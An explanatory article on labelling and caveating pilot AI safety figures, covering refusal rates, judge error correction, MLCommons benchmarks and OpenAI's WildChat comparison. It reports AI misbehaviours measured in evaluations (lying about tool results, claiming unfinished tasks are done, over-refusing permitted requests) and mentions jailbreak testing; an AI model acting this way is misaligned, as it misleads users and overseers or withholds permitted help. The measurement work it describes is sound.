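# Pilot AI safety data: how to label preliminary figures and keep the caveats attached

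## What a pilot safety dataset is and why its figures need labels

Companies that build AI chatbots, and the outside groups that test them, publish figures about how safely the systems behave, such as the share of requests a chatbot declines or the share of its replies that break a safety rule. Many of these figures come from a pilot dataset, which is data gathered early, in small quantity or from only part of the intended population, to test a method or get a first estimate. Pilot data are useful because nobody can measure how a system behaves across all its users before it is released, and a team that first tries its method on a thousand conversations will find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. But a pilot figure can mislead when people quote it without the conditions under which it holds.

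A caveat states what a figure does not show or what people should not use it for. A label is a short standard mark or phrase, attached to a dataset or figure, that stands for its caveats. For example, "preliminary" beside an early estimate of economic growth is a label for caveats explained on other pages, such as which firms have yet to send in their returns.

### What the figures count

Evaluators can take conversations from production traffic, which consists of real users' conversations with a deployed AI system, or they can write prompts themselves, send them to the system and score the replies. A fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Production traffic reflects what people actually ask, but it is private, and seriously dangerous requests are rare in it. Benchmark writers can include as many dangerous requests as they like, so a benchmark score does not measure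 how often something goes wrong in real use. That frequency depends on prevalence, which is how common a behaviour or type of conversation is in the population of interest, and in a benchmark the writers set the prevalence themselves.

The refusal rate is the share of requests, conversations or sessions in which the system declines to help. The rate depends heavily on which unit is counted. If a user makes ten requests in one conversation and the system declines one, the refusal rate is 10% by request and 100% by conversation.

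Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on what people asked for. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the testing firm's safety index, which counts refusals of harmful requests in a model's favour. The index also includes the share of harmless requests that the model answers, since otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. Over-refusal means declining a request that the developer's own policy allows. For example, a model is probably over-refusing if a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and it gives only the number of a crisis line.

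Many developers also run a separate safety classifier, a program that reads the traffic and marks some of it for blocking. The share it marks is the flag rate. This differs from the refusal rate, though the two are easy to confuse. A chatbot may decline requests that the classifier lets through, and the classifier may block requests that the chatbot would have answered.

### How data can be partial

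Collecting more data fixes a shortage of cases but not the other defects that make a dataset partial. A sample with thirty refusals can provide a rough overall refusal rate but almost no information about how refusals differ by topic.

A sample can also have the wrong users, and making it larger does not fix this. Every sample has a sampling frame, the set of users or conversations from which it could have been drawn, and people outside the frame cannot appear in the sample. WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, is very large by research standards, but all of it comes from volunteers who agreed to share their chats. A dataset can also miss a whole language or a whole hazard, as when a test includes no prompts about elections. Figures also become outdated because developers keep changing their systems, so a rate measured last spring describes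 the model as it was then.

The figures also depend on the judge, the person or AI model that decides whether a response counts as a refusal or a failure. A judge's accuracy has two measures, sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly passes). If nobody has compared the judge's decisions with careful human ones, both are unknown, however many conversations it has judged.

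### One figure, from the log to the ministry

An imaginary developer logs 2 million conversations in the launch week of a chatbot. Its engineers remove users who opted out of research, keep only the English conversations and draw 1,000 of them at random. An AI judge marks 30 as refusals. The technical report accurately states, "In a sample of 1,000 English conversations from launch week, the judge marked 3% as refusals." The report's summary shortens this to "the model refuses 3% of requests". A newspaper multiplies 3% by 2 million and reports that the chatbot turned away 60,000 users. Later, an official deciding whether refused users need a right of appeal finds the 3% and concludes that the problem is small.

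The engineers can still see everything they left out. Readers of the technical report can see the restriction to English but have no way of knowing about the opt-outs. They also see only a percentage, not the conversations the judge classified, and this may be the most serious loss. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It would then wrongly flag 2% of nearly a thousand ordinary conversations, or about 20, so two thirds of the "refusals" would be mistakes and the true rate would be about 1.1%. Sampling error matters less here, since the 95% confidence interval (a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples) runs from roughly 2% to 4%.

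The summary also loses the unit. The judge counted conversations, but the summary refers to requests and the newspaper to users. If every user had ten conversations, a rate of 3% by conversation could mean that anywhere from 3% to 30% of users met a refusal. The 60,000 is a derived figure, which means it was computed from other numbers. It looks more solid than the 3%, even though it has all the same weaknesses and also assumes that conversations in other languages follow the same pattern.

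Nobody in this chain lied. The developer had recorded most of the missing facts as metadata, which is structured information stored with a figure to record how, when and from what it was made. But people passed the figure on without the metadata.

### Four kinds of caveat

The caveats that the official needed fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | How precise the figure is | "This rate rests on 30 refusals, too few to compare topics." |
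| Coverage | Which users, languages, hazards and versions it describes | "The sample contains only English conversations from the launch week of one model version." |
| Measurement | Whether the count itself is right | "An AI model decided what was a refusal, and nobody has checked its decisions." |
| Permitted use | Which decisions it can support | "Do not use this figure to compare developers or to set a legal limit." |

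Keeping these caveats separate is useful because they need different fixes. A larger sample addresses a caveat about the amount of data, but not one about coverage. A caveat about measurement remains until people check the judge's work.

Other caveats state facts about the data, but a caveat about permitted use is an instruction based on someone's view of what is at stake. The same 3% figure may be good enough for an engineer choosing which bug to fix first and useless to a regulator. Use caveats have a large practical advantage because a hurried reader can follow them without understanding any statistics, but they don't give that reader a reason to do so.

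### A benchmark that nobody was supposed to use

In April 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for its tests of computing speed, released v0.5 of a safety benchmark as a proof of concept. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) warns in both its abstract and its executive summary that the benchmark "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems".

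The benchmark's coverage was also limited. It tested a single use case, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. The group had drawn up 13 hazard categories but wrote tests for only seven, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. The six without tests included privacy, defamation and elections. No prompt used the tricks skilled users use to get around a model's safeguards. The group also didn't test for over-refusal, because it lacked the resources to judge it, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

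The dataset's 43,090 prompts are much less varied than their number suggests. Vidgen and colleagues made them by inserting 725 sentence fragments into 32 templates, and 27,250 of the prompts, or 63%, belong to the hate category.

Measurement was the weakest part. Vidgen and colleagues ran 13 models and collected 560,170 replies, of which the judge, an AI safety filter called LlamaGuard, flagged 4.8% as unsafe. Three trained annotators then checked 660 flagged and 660 unflagged replies. They found that only 358 of the flagged replies were unsafe, as were 88 of the unflagged ones. The group put the judge's accuracy on the full dataset at 85.6% and considered that sufficient for a trial version. But if the annotators' findings held for all 560,170 replies, about 15% would be unsafe, three times the share that LlamaGuard flagged. A judge that is right 86% of the time can evidently produce a rate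 that is wrong by a factor of three. The 15% is not a sound estimate either, because the group spread its checks across models and hazards instead of drawing replies at random.

Besides its one-sentence warning, the group withheld the names of all 13 models, five of which got the worst overall grade, "high risk". This probably protected the results better than the warning did, because newspapers can do little with a result about an unnamed chatbot and buyers can't use it at all. The group's rules for later versions require anyone who publishes a result to give the version number and to declare results from withdrawn versions "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision making". *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that the group's list of known problems became the starting point of BenchRisk, a method for scoring how badly benchmarks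 can mislead their users.

### AILuminate, the successor

MLCommons replaced v0.5 in December 2024 with AILuminate v1.0, which has over 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A French version followed, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). AILuminate dropped the ban on use and reversed the purpose. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a single overall grade meant to help non-technical people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy or release a system.

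Of the five grades, "Excellent" requires that at most 0.1% of replies break the rules. The other four depend on how a system's violation rate compares with that of a reference, built from the two best-scoring models among small, openly available ones. A system is "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference's. These four grades are therefore derived from a ratio of two rates, and a reader cannot work out either rate from the word "Good" alone.

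Both versions include the caveats about measurement and coverage. Contractors wrote the prompts, and each test consists of one prompt and one reply. Ghosh and colleagues say the judge's errors were the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and acknowledge that the resulting error band can span several grades. It is hard to see how a grade can decide a purchase if its error band includes neighboring grades. The researchers respond that the same judge, with the same bias, also scores the reference system, so much of the error cancels. That is a fair point, but it holds only if the judge errs about equally often on both systems.

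MLCommons' Q&A page, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, adds that the test does not measure usefulness. A system could therefore pass by refusing to answer, though MLCommons thinks such a system would be an outlier. Buyers should not rely on the benchmark alone. For the purposes of the test, any change that affects how a system turns a prompt into a reply, even a new setting, makes it a different system. Under that strict definition, a grade no longer applies after the next update.

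MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that states its grade to give the language, the benchmark's full name and version, the system, and the date it looked up the result. Anyone who combines several results must cite each one and explain the method. The only text that companies must reproduce word for word is a trademark notice. These rules are good and stricter than most, but they preserve only part of the coverage caveat and do not require the error band.

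Caveats can also become outdated. The limitations on MLCommons' French results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, still include a warning about hazards missing from v0.5, above a list of the 12 hazards the current version tests. The page also describes the benchmark as being in English. Someone seems to have copied the text from an earlier version without rereading it, and a reader who notices has less reason to trust the warnings that still hold.

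By 2026 AILuminate had grown into a family of benchmarks. MLCommons lists its safety test as available in English, French and Chinese, but further down the same page it describes Chinese as still in development. The newest published results concern jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. As in 2024, MLCommons has released a draft benchmark numbered v0.5 and removed the models' names. The benchmark's judge marks 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe and 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe, error rates that MLCommons calls "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". If the second rate held for every kind of reply, a chatbot that never broke a rule would appear to break a rule in about three replies out of ten. MLCommons planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026, but its overview page still listed the draft in June.

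The grades also reach policymakers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" in ordinary use and that every model tested was less safe under jailbreak attempts. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that will include a "risk label" summarising benchmark results for decision-makers and non-specialists. It named procurement and corporate governance among the label's uses but did not say whether the label would show the error band.

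## What sampling theory says about small and partial samples

An error band like the one missing from AILuminate's grades takes only a few lines of arithmetic to calculate for a simple rate. In a hypothetical pilot, a developer asks 80 volunteers each to share five of their conversations with a new chatbot. An AI judge reads all 400 and marks six as refusals, so the refusal rate is 1.5% of conversations. Later details about the pilot's users and judge are also invented, but statisticians use the same formulas on real data.

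### Two intervals for six refusals

The simplest confidence interval starts from the standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true rate. If a fraction p of n independent conversations are refusals, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the pilot, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.7%. The 1.96 used to calculate the interval comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its use rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations closely follow a bell curve. The pilot has only six refusals, so this approximation may be poor.

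The formula is unreliable for rare events because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. If a sample happens to contain too few refusals, the standard error is also too small and the interval too narrow. With one, two or three refusals in 400, the lower end of the interval falls below zero. With none, the interval has zero width, and the developer could report a rate of 0% with no margin of error.

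The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It contains every candidate true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with a fresh standard error for each candidate. Solving for the two ends gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the pilot this comes to 0.7% to 3.2%. The interval is lopsided, as it should be. The simple interval excludes a true rate of 3%, even though that rate would produce six or fewer refusals about 4% of the time, which is unlikely but believable. It also includes a true rate of 0.31%, which would produce six or more refusals less than 0.2% of the time.

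Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, simple 95% intervals covered the true value 92.5% of the time. The simulated models had accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so most were far from the extremes, where the simple formula does worst. If the true refusal rate is 0.5%, about 13% of 400-conversation samples will contain no refusals, and the simple interval will cover the true rate only 86% of the time. The Wilson interval will cover it 95% of the time.

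The full title of the paper warns against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but a pilot of 400 isn't necessarily safe either, because for rare events the number of refusals matters more than the number of conversations. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a safe sample size. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to apply and no worse on large samples, so nobody needs to find the threshold. They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and updates that assumption with the data. For the pilot, the Bayesian interval is also 0.7% to 3.2%.

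### When no refusals turn up

If the judge had found no refusals, the developer could estimate an upper limit for the true rate by dividing 3 by the number of conversations, which is known as the rule of three. With a true rate of 1%, each conversation has a 99% chance of not being a refusal, so the chance of finding no refusals in 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher true rate would make that result even less likely. So 300 conversations without a refusal are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

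If a pilot of 400 conversations finds no refusals, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 refusals per million conversations. AILuminate's top grade allows violations in at most 0.1% of replies, and a tester would need 3,000 replies with no violations to support a claim that a system meets that limit. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 replies with no violations.

Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. NCCIH's *Pilot Studies*, a guidance page from a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, lists trying to assess a treatment's safety among the most common misuses of pilots. One good reason is the rule of three. If none of the 30 patients in a trial has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be one in ten.

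The rule also depends on the judge detecting refusals. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, put its judge's sensitivity at roughly 20%, counted by type of failure. At that sensitivity, 300 conversations without a flag would only rule out rates above 5%. A reader who doesn't know the sensitivity can't set an upper limit on the rate. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a judge's 0% result cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

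### Telling 1% from 0.5%

Developers often want to know whether a change made a difference, which takes far more data than a rough estimate of one rate. Suppose the true refusal rate is 1% before a change and 0.5% after it. The developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group is

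n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 is the value from the normal distribution for 80% power. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the required sample is about 4,700 conversations in each group. At that size, the developer would expect roughly 47 refusals before the change and 23 after it. With 400 conversations in each group, the expected counts are four and two, and the chance of detecting the difference is about 13%.

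Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of this formula for two models that answer the same questions. In the paper's worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 970 questions, so Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. That number is reasonable for accuracy scores but too low for rates near 1%, where even halving the rate changes it by only half a percentage point.

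### Planning the full study from the pilot

Suppose the developer changes a setting, collects 400 new conversations and finds two refusals instead of six. If the team plans the full study around that drop, from 1.5% to 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,550 conversations per group. But if the setting really cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%, a study of that size has only a 36% chance of detecting the change. With the same true rates, about 27% of such pairs of pilots would show no change or a rise, in which case the team might well have given up.

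Kraemer and colleagues argued in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006) that when clinical researchers use a pilot to decide whether a study is worth doing and how large to make it, they will most likely abandon worthwhile studies and make the remaining ones too small. Both errors occur because a pilot leads to a full study mainly when its effect looks large, and in small samples many effects that look large owe much of their size to chance.

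By the simple formula, the interval around the pilot's drop runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. Boston University's *BERD Seminar on Pilot Studies* (2018) notes that intervals from pilots typically include both positive and negative effects, as this one does. It also describes Kraemer's alternative, in which researchers take only the control group's figures from the pilot and decide separately how large an effect would be worth finding. For a chatbot, the pilot would supply the current refusal rate, and the product team would decide what reduction matters to users.

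This is better, although when events are rare, even the estimate of the current rate is uncertain. To detect a halving of the rate, the developer needs about 1,400 conversations per group if the true rate is at the top of the Wilson interval, and about 6,700 if it is at the bottom. The cautious choice is to plan for the larger sample.

Pilots are still useful for planning. *A tutorial on pilot studies* calls their use in sample-size calculations especially sensible where no earlier data exist, and its warning is about estimates of treatment effects. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists what a pilot should estimate instead, including recruitment rates, how much outcomes vary, and how similar the observations within a group are, which matters a great deal for conversation data.

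### Five conversations from one person

The calculations so far assumed 400 independent conversations, but the pilot has only 80 people. If one volunteer writes crime novels and keeps asking about poisons, four of the six refusals might come from that volunteer.

The usual measure of this is the within-user correlation. It is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than strangers' and 1 if all of them turn out the same way. Suppose it is 0.3. With an overall rate of 1.5%, a user who has had one refusal then has about a 31% chance of a refusal in any other given conversation. The loss of information follows from the design effect:

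design effect = 1 + (conversations per user − 1) × correlation

Here the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The pilot's 400 conversations therefore carry about as much information as 400 / 2.2, or about 180, independent ones, and the Wilson interval widens to between 0.5% and 4.5%. With the same five conversations per user, the full study would also need over 10,000 conversations in each group, instead of 4,700, to tell 1% from 0.5%.

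Six refusals are too few to estimate the correlation between conversations from the same person, so the developer would have to take a value from larger datasets or show the result for several values. At a correlation of 0.1, the pilot is equivalent to about 286 independent conversations, and at 0.6 to only about 118. Asking 400 people for one conversation each would avoid the problem, though recruiting them costs more.

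The effect on real benchmarks can be larger than in this example. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one, so the benchmark was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The v0.5 safety benchmark reused its sentence fragments across many prompts, so it is an obvious candidate for the same correction. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For the pilot, that would mean writing "400 conversations from 80 users", a short caveat that lets readers see the conversations may not be independent.

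Clustered standard errors still rely on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer and colleagues found that these errors also failed on small samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Correcting for the judge

The six refusals are also only the judge's opinion. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The rate it reports combines the refusals it catches with the ordinary conversations it wrongly flags:

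observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the pilot, this is 0.005 divided by 0.89, or about 0.6%. In a sample of 400, that means roughly two real refusals, which the judge catches, and four false flags among the other 398 conversations.

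Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the pilot's judge, false flags and missed refusals cancel out at a true refusal rate of about 9%. Below that rate, false flags outnumber missed refusals, so the judge overstates how common refusals are.

The correction depends on accurate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and at low rates specificity matters far more. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be zero, and if it were 100%, the corrected rate would be 1.7%. At 98%, the formula would give a negative rate, which analysts conventionally replace with zero. Even at 99%, the lower end of the pilot's Wilson interval gives a negative corrected rate, because 0.7% is less than the 1% that false flags alone would produce.

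Developers have to estimate these figures by having people check the judge's work. Suppose the checkers find two false flags in 200 ordinary conversations and five misses in 50 real refusals. Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes the uncertainty from these checks, and for the pilot it runs from 0% to 3.0%. About 60% of the variance behind that interval comes from the 200 checks of ordinary conversations, most of the rest comes from the pilot's own sample, and the 50 refusals contribute almost nothing. A developer who can pay for more checking would therefore gain more from checking ordinary conversations than refusals.

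Putting 182 conversations in place of 400, to allow for clustering as well, stretches the interval to 4.3%.

| Calculation for the invented pilot | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple normal formula | 1.5% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Wilson | 1.5% | 0.7% to 3.2% |
| Wilson, allowing for clustering | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| Corrected for the judge | 0.6% | 0% to 3.0% |
| Corrected for the judge, allowing for clustering | 0.6% | 0% to 4.3% |

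There is some disagreement about how to choose the conversations that people check. The pilot contains only about two real refusals, so the 50 in the example must come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this because it stays unbiased even when refusals are much more common in the checked set than in the sample. That is true as long as the judge is equally accurate on both sets, but refusals that a developer deliberately provokes may be easier to spot than half-refusals in real use.

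The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, in which people label a random part of the sample, measure the judge's error on that part and adjust the overall rate accordingly. This method doesn't need cases from elsewhere, but the labelled part has to include some real refusals. If people labelled 50 randomly chosen conversations from the pilot, there would be about a three in four chance that none was a real refusal.

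Teams should also be wary of measuring a judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct the results for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the judge behaves the same way with every model. Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of model A's conversations as refusals and 2.2% of model B's, with a specificity of 99% for A but only 98% for B. A shared correction would make B appear to refuse more often. Correcting each model separately gives refusal rates of 1.1% for A and 0.2% for B.

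### When almost every flag is false

False flags can far outnumber correct ones when the behaviour is very rare. For example, if a dangerous kind of request appears in 1 conversation out of 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 real cases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9% catches 99 of them, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is about 1,000. Only 9% of its roughly 1,100 flags are correct, and the flag rate is about eleven times the true rate. Improving the sensitivity to 100% would add one correct flag, while improving the specificity to 99.99% would remove about 900 false ones.

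In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest system that uses an AI judge to estimate what share of the content users view breaks a policy. They calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune the judge mainly to avoid false flags, and treat any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until someone has checked it. Their rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented pilot, the false-positive rate is two thirds of the measured rate, well above that threshold.

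Dobi and colleagues add that most of their false positives fall close to the policy line, so an inflated figure still reflects content users would rather not see. Similarly, a judge that labels refusals may wrongly flag replies that helped but lectured the user first. Those replies might be worth counting separately, but they don't belong in a refusal rate.

Even the correction fails when the behaviour is rare enough. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, warns that at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000, a judge without near-perfect specificity produces more false positives than real cases, making the corrected count meaningless. The study avoided this by narrowing the reports to a group in which the judge's positive rate was about a thousand times higher and correcting only within that group. An AI developer could similarly narrow its conversations with a keyword filter,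 but would then need to sample the excluded ones, since any cases among them would otherwise go uncounted.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

All these intervals describe what would happen if the developer drew more conversations from people like the 80 volunteers. Suppose that only 5% of users would ever volunteer, and that 1.5% of their conversations are refusals, compared with 4% for everyone else, perhaps because people with sensitive questions don't share their chats. If both groups use the chatbot equally often, the overall rate is about 3.9%. Collecting 400,000 volunteer conversations instead of 400 would narrow the interval to between 1.46% and 1.54%, but it would still miss the overall rate by more than two percentage points.

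No interval formula can correct for people missing from the sampling frame, because it uses only the observed rate and the sample size, and neither contains any information about them. Without assumptions about those people, the overall refusal rate could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if the other 95% of conversations contained no refusals, to about 95%, if all of them were refusals. Both extremes are implausible, but we need information from outside the sample to rule them out.

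Weighting can help if the developer knows how volunteers differ from other users. If volunteers use the chatbot for programming twice as often as everyone else, the analyst can count each of their programming conversations as half. This works only if volunteers who ask about programming get refused as often as other people who ask about it, and the analyst cannot check this from the sample. Weighting also cannot correct for groups with no volunteers. Comparisons with full deployment data can show how large these gaps are in practice.

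An uneven sample can still give unbiased estimates. Dobi and colleagues oversample content that looks risky so that their judge reviews enough violations. They know each item's chance of selection and divide by it afterwards, which removes the distortion. They also give every item some chance of selection, including new content that no model has scored yet. A volunteer sample lacks both safeguards, because nobody knows how likely each user was to volunteer, and many had no chance of doing so.

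Benchmark prompts usually don't come from a sampling frame at all. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. This assumption makes the mathematics possible, but the questions were written by someone, not drawn at random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar ones. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval, and two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. For a safety figure, the wider population is nearly always the one that matters, though even that population isn't the same as the questions users ask.

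### Current guidance on error bars

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for error bars on AI evaluations. Miller recommends reporting the standard error in parentheses next to each score, using clustered standard errors where questions come in groups, comparing models question by question when they took the same test, and calculating statistical power in advance. Bowyer and colleagues agree with the aim but object to the normal approximation behind the formulas. They disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests, since Miller also assumes a large number of questions. For refusal rates, though, Bowyer and colleagues' paper is the better guide.

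*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson's interval for yes-or-no data, such as refusals, in evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. It advises strongly against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the sample, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow at these sizes. Like the simple formula, the bootstrap fails when a sample contains no refusals, because redrawing from that sample can never produce one.

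Researchers often show that an AI judge agrees well with people on a small sample, and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. Arawjo concludes that they should never test raw judge scores and should always correct them with human labels. In one set of simulations with yes-or-no scores, the judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Tests on its raw scores still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Consistent bias in the judge's errors can look like a real difference between models, and a high agreement score doesn't rule out that bias.

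Government guidance is newer and more general. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, as ExecutiveGov reported, and advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not extend results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. The February report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), is more technical. It proposes statistical models that estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and tests them on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The statistical models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose.

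In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The network has ten government members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to use power analysis when judging whether a benchmark has enough questions. But it deals mostly with tests of capability and leaves out refusal testing, evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a given way, and the interpretation of results.

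Most benchmark papers do not apply sampling theory. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 published benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

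## Partial samples compared with full deployment data

Only developers can test how much it matters whom a sample leaves out, because the test requires measuring the same behaviour in the partial sample and in production traffic, which only they can see. In 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published such comparisons. Both companies used WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' ChatGPT conversations, as the partial sample.

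### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, asked whether outsiders could use WildChat to estimate how often OpenAI's models fail in real use. Both work at OpenAI, so they could check the answer. WildChat's original replies came from the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers took a random sample of about 100,000 conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. They did this with five models: o3 and the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all of which reason through a problem before answering.

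An AI judge built on GPT-5 Thinking then checked the new replies for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven are types of content OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other eight are what OpenAI calls misalignment, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished an incomplete task. For each model, the researchers compared the failure rates on WildChat with those in production traffic, estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in more than 3 of every 100,000 conversations will usually appear at least once in a sample of 100,000.

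On average, the WildChat rates were off by a factor of roughly three, so a failure that occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies might be estimated at 10 or 90. For 95% of the estimates, the error was at most a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.65, so the WildChat rates account for about 42% of the variation in the production rates.

Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate". That seems fair for telling rare failures from common ones, since the rates span four orders of magnitude and a threefold error is small by comparison. But the predictions are not accurate enough to enforce a limit. If a developer promised to keep some failure below 10 in 100,000, a WildChat rate of 5 in 100,000 would not show that it had kept the promise.

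WildChat is also a weak guide to which of two models is safer. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the WildChat and production rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. In the companion paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given failure less often. They were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

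### The agentic categories

Six of the eight misalignment categories are mostly relevant to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out a task in many steps. They include lying about what a tool returned and promising to keep working in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these six were about 37 times larger than those for the other categories.

The 37 is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sheahan and Carroll's results, which include an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories. Even if the estimates for the two non-agentic categories were perfect, the other six could average no more than about 4.5-fold, far too little to produce a ratio of 37. The two numbers must come from different calculations. Sheahan and Carroll describe the 37 as based on "raw" errors, which may explain the discrepancy, because a raw ratio can become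 enormous when one of the two rates is close to zero. A separate test that allows for sampling noise also found significantly larger errors in the agentic categories. A caveat can safely include the finding that WildChat predicts agentic failures less accurately than non-agentic ones, but it shouldn't cite the 37.

### Volunteers, old chats, short chats and few tools

WildChat's volunteers shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. People with embarrassing or risky questions had reason to go elsewhere, and Sheahan and Carroll expected the volunteers' chats to underrepresent sensitive uses. Their study can't separate this effect from the others, so it's unclear how much of the error it explains.

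The conversations are also two to three years older than the traffic they are meant to represent. People now ask for different things, and the earlier replies in each conversation come from a weaker model, so the new model has to continue from those. Even a gap of a few weeks can matter. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates, such as changes to its models' standing instructions.

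About 67% of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. The greetings have little effect on the failure rates, lowering each by only 3% even if none of them leads to a failure. The shortage of long conversations is probably a more serious problem for measuring failures that develop gradually, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on the chatbot.

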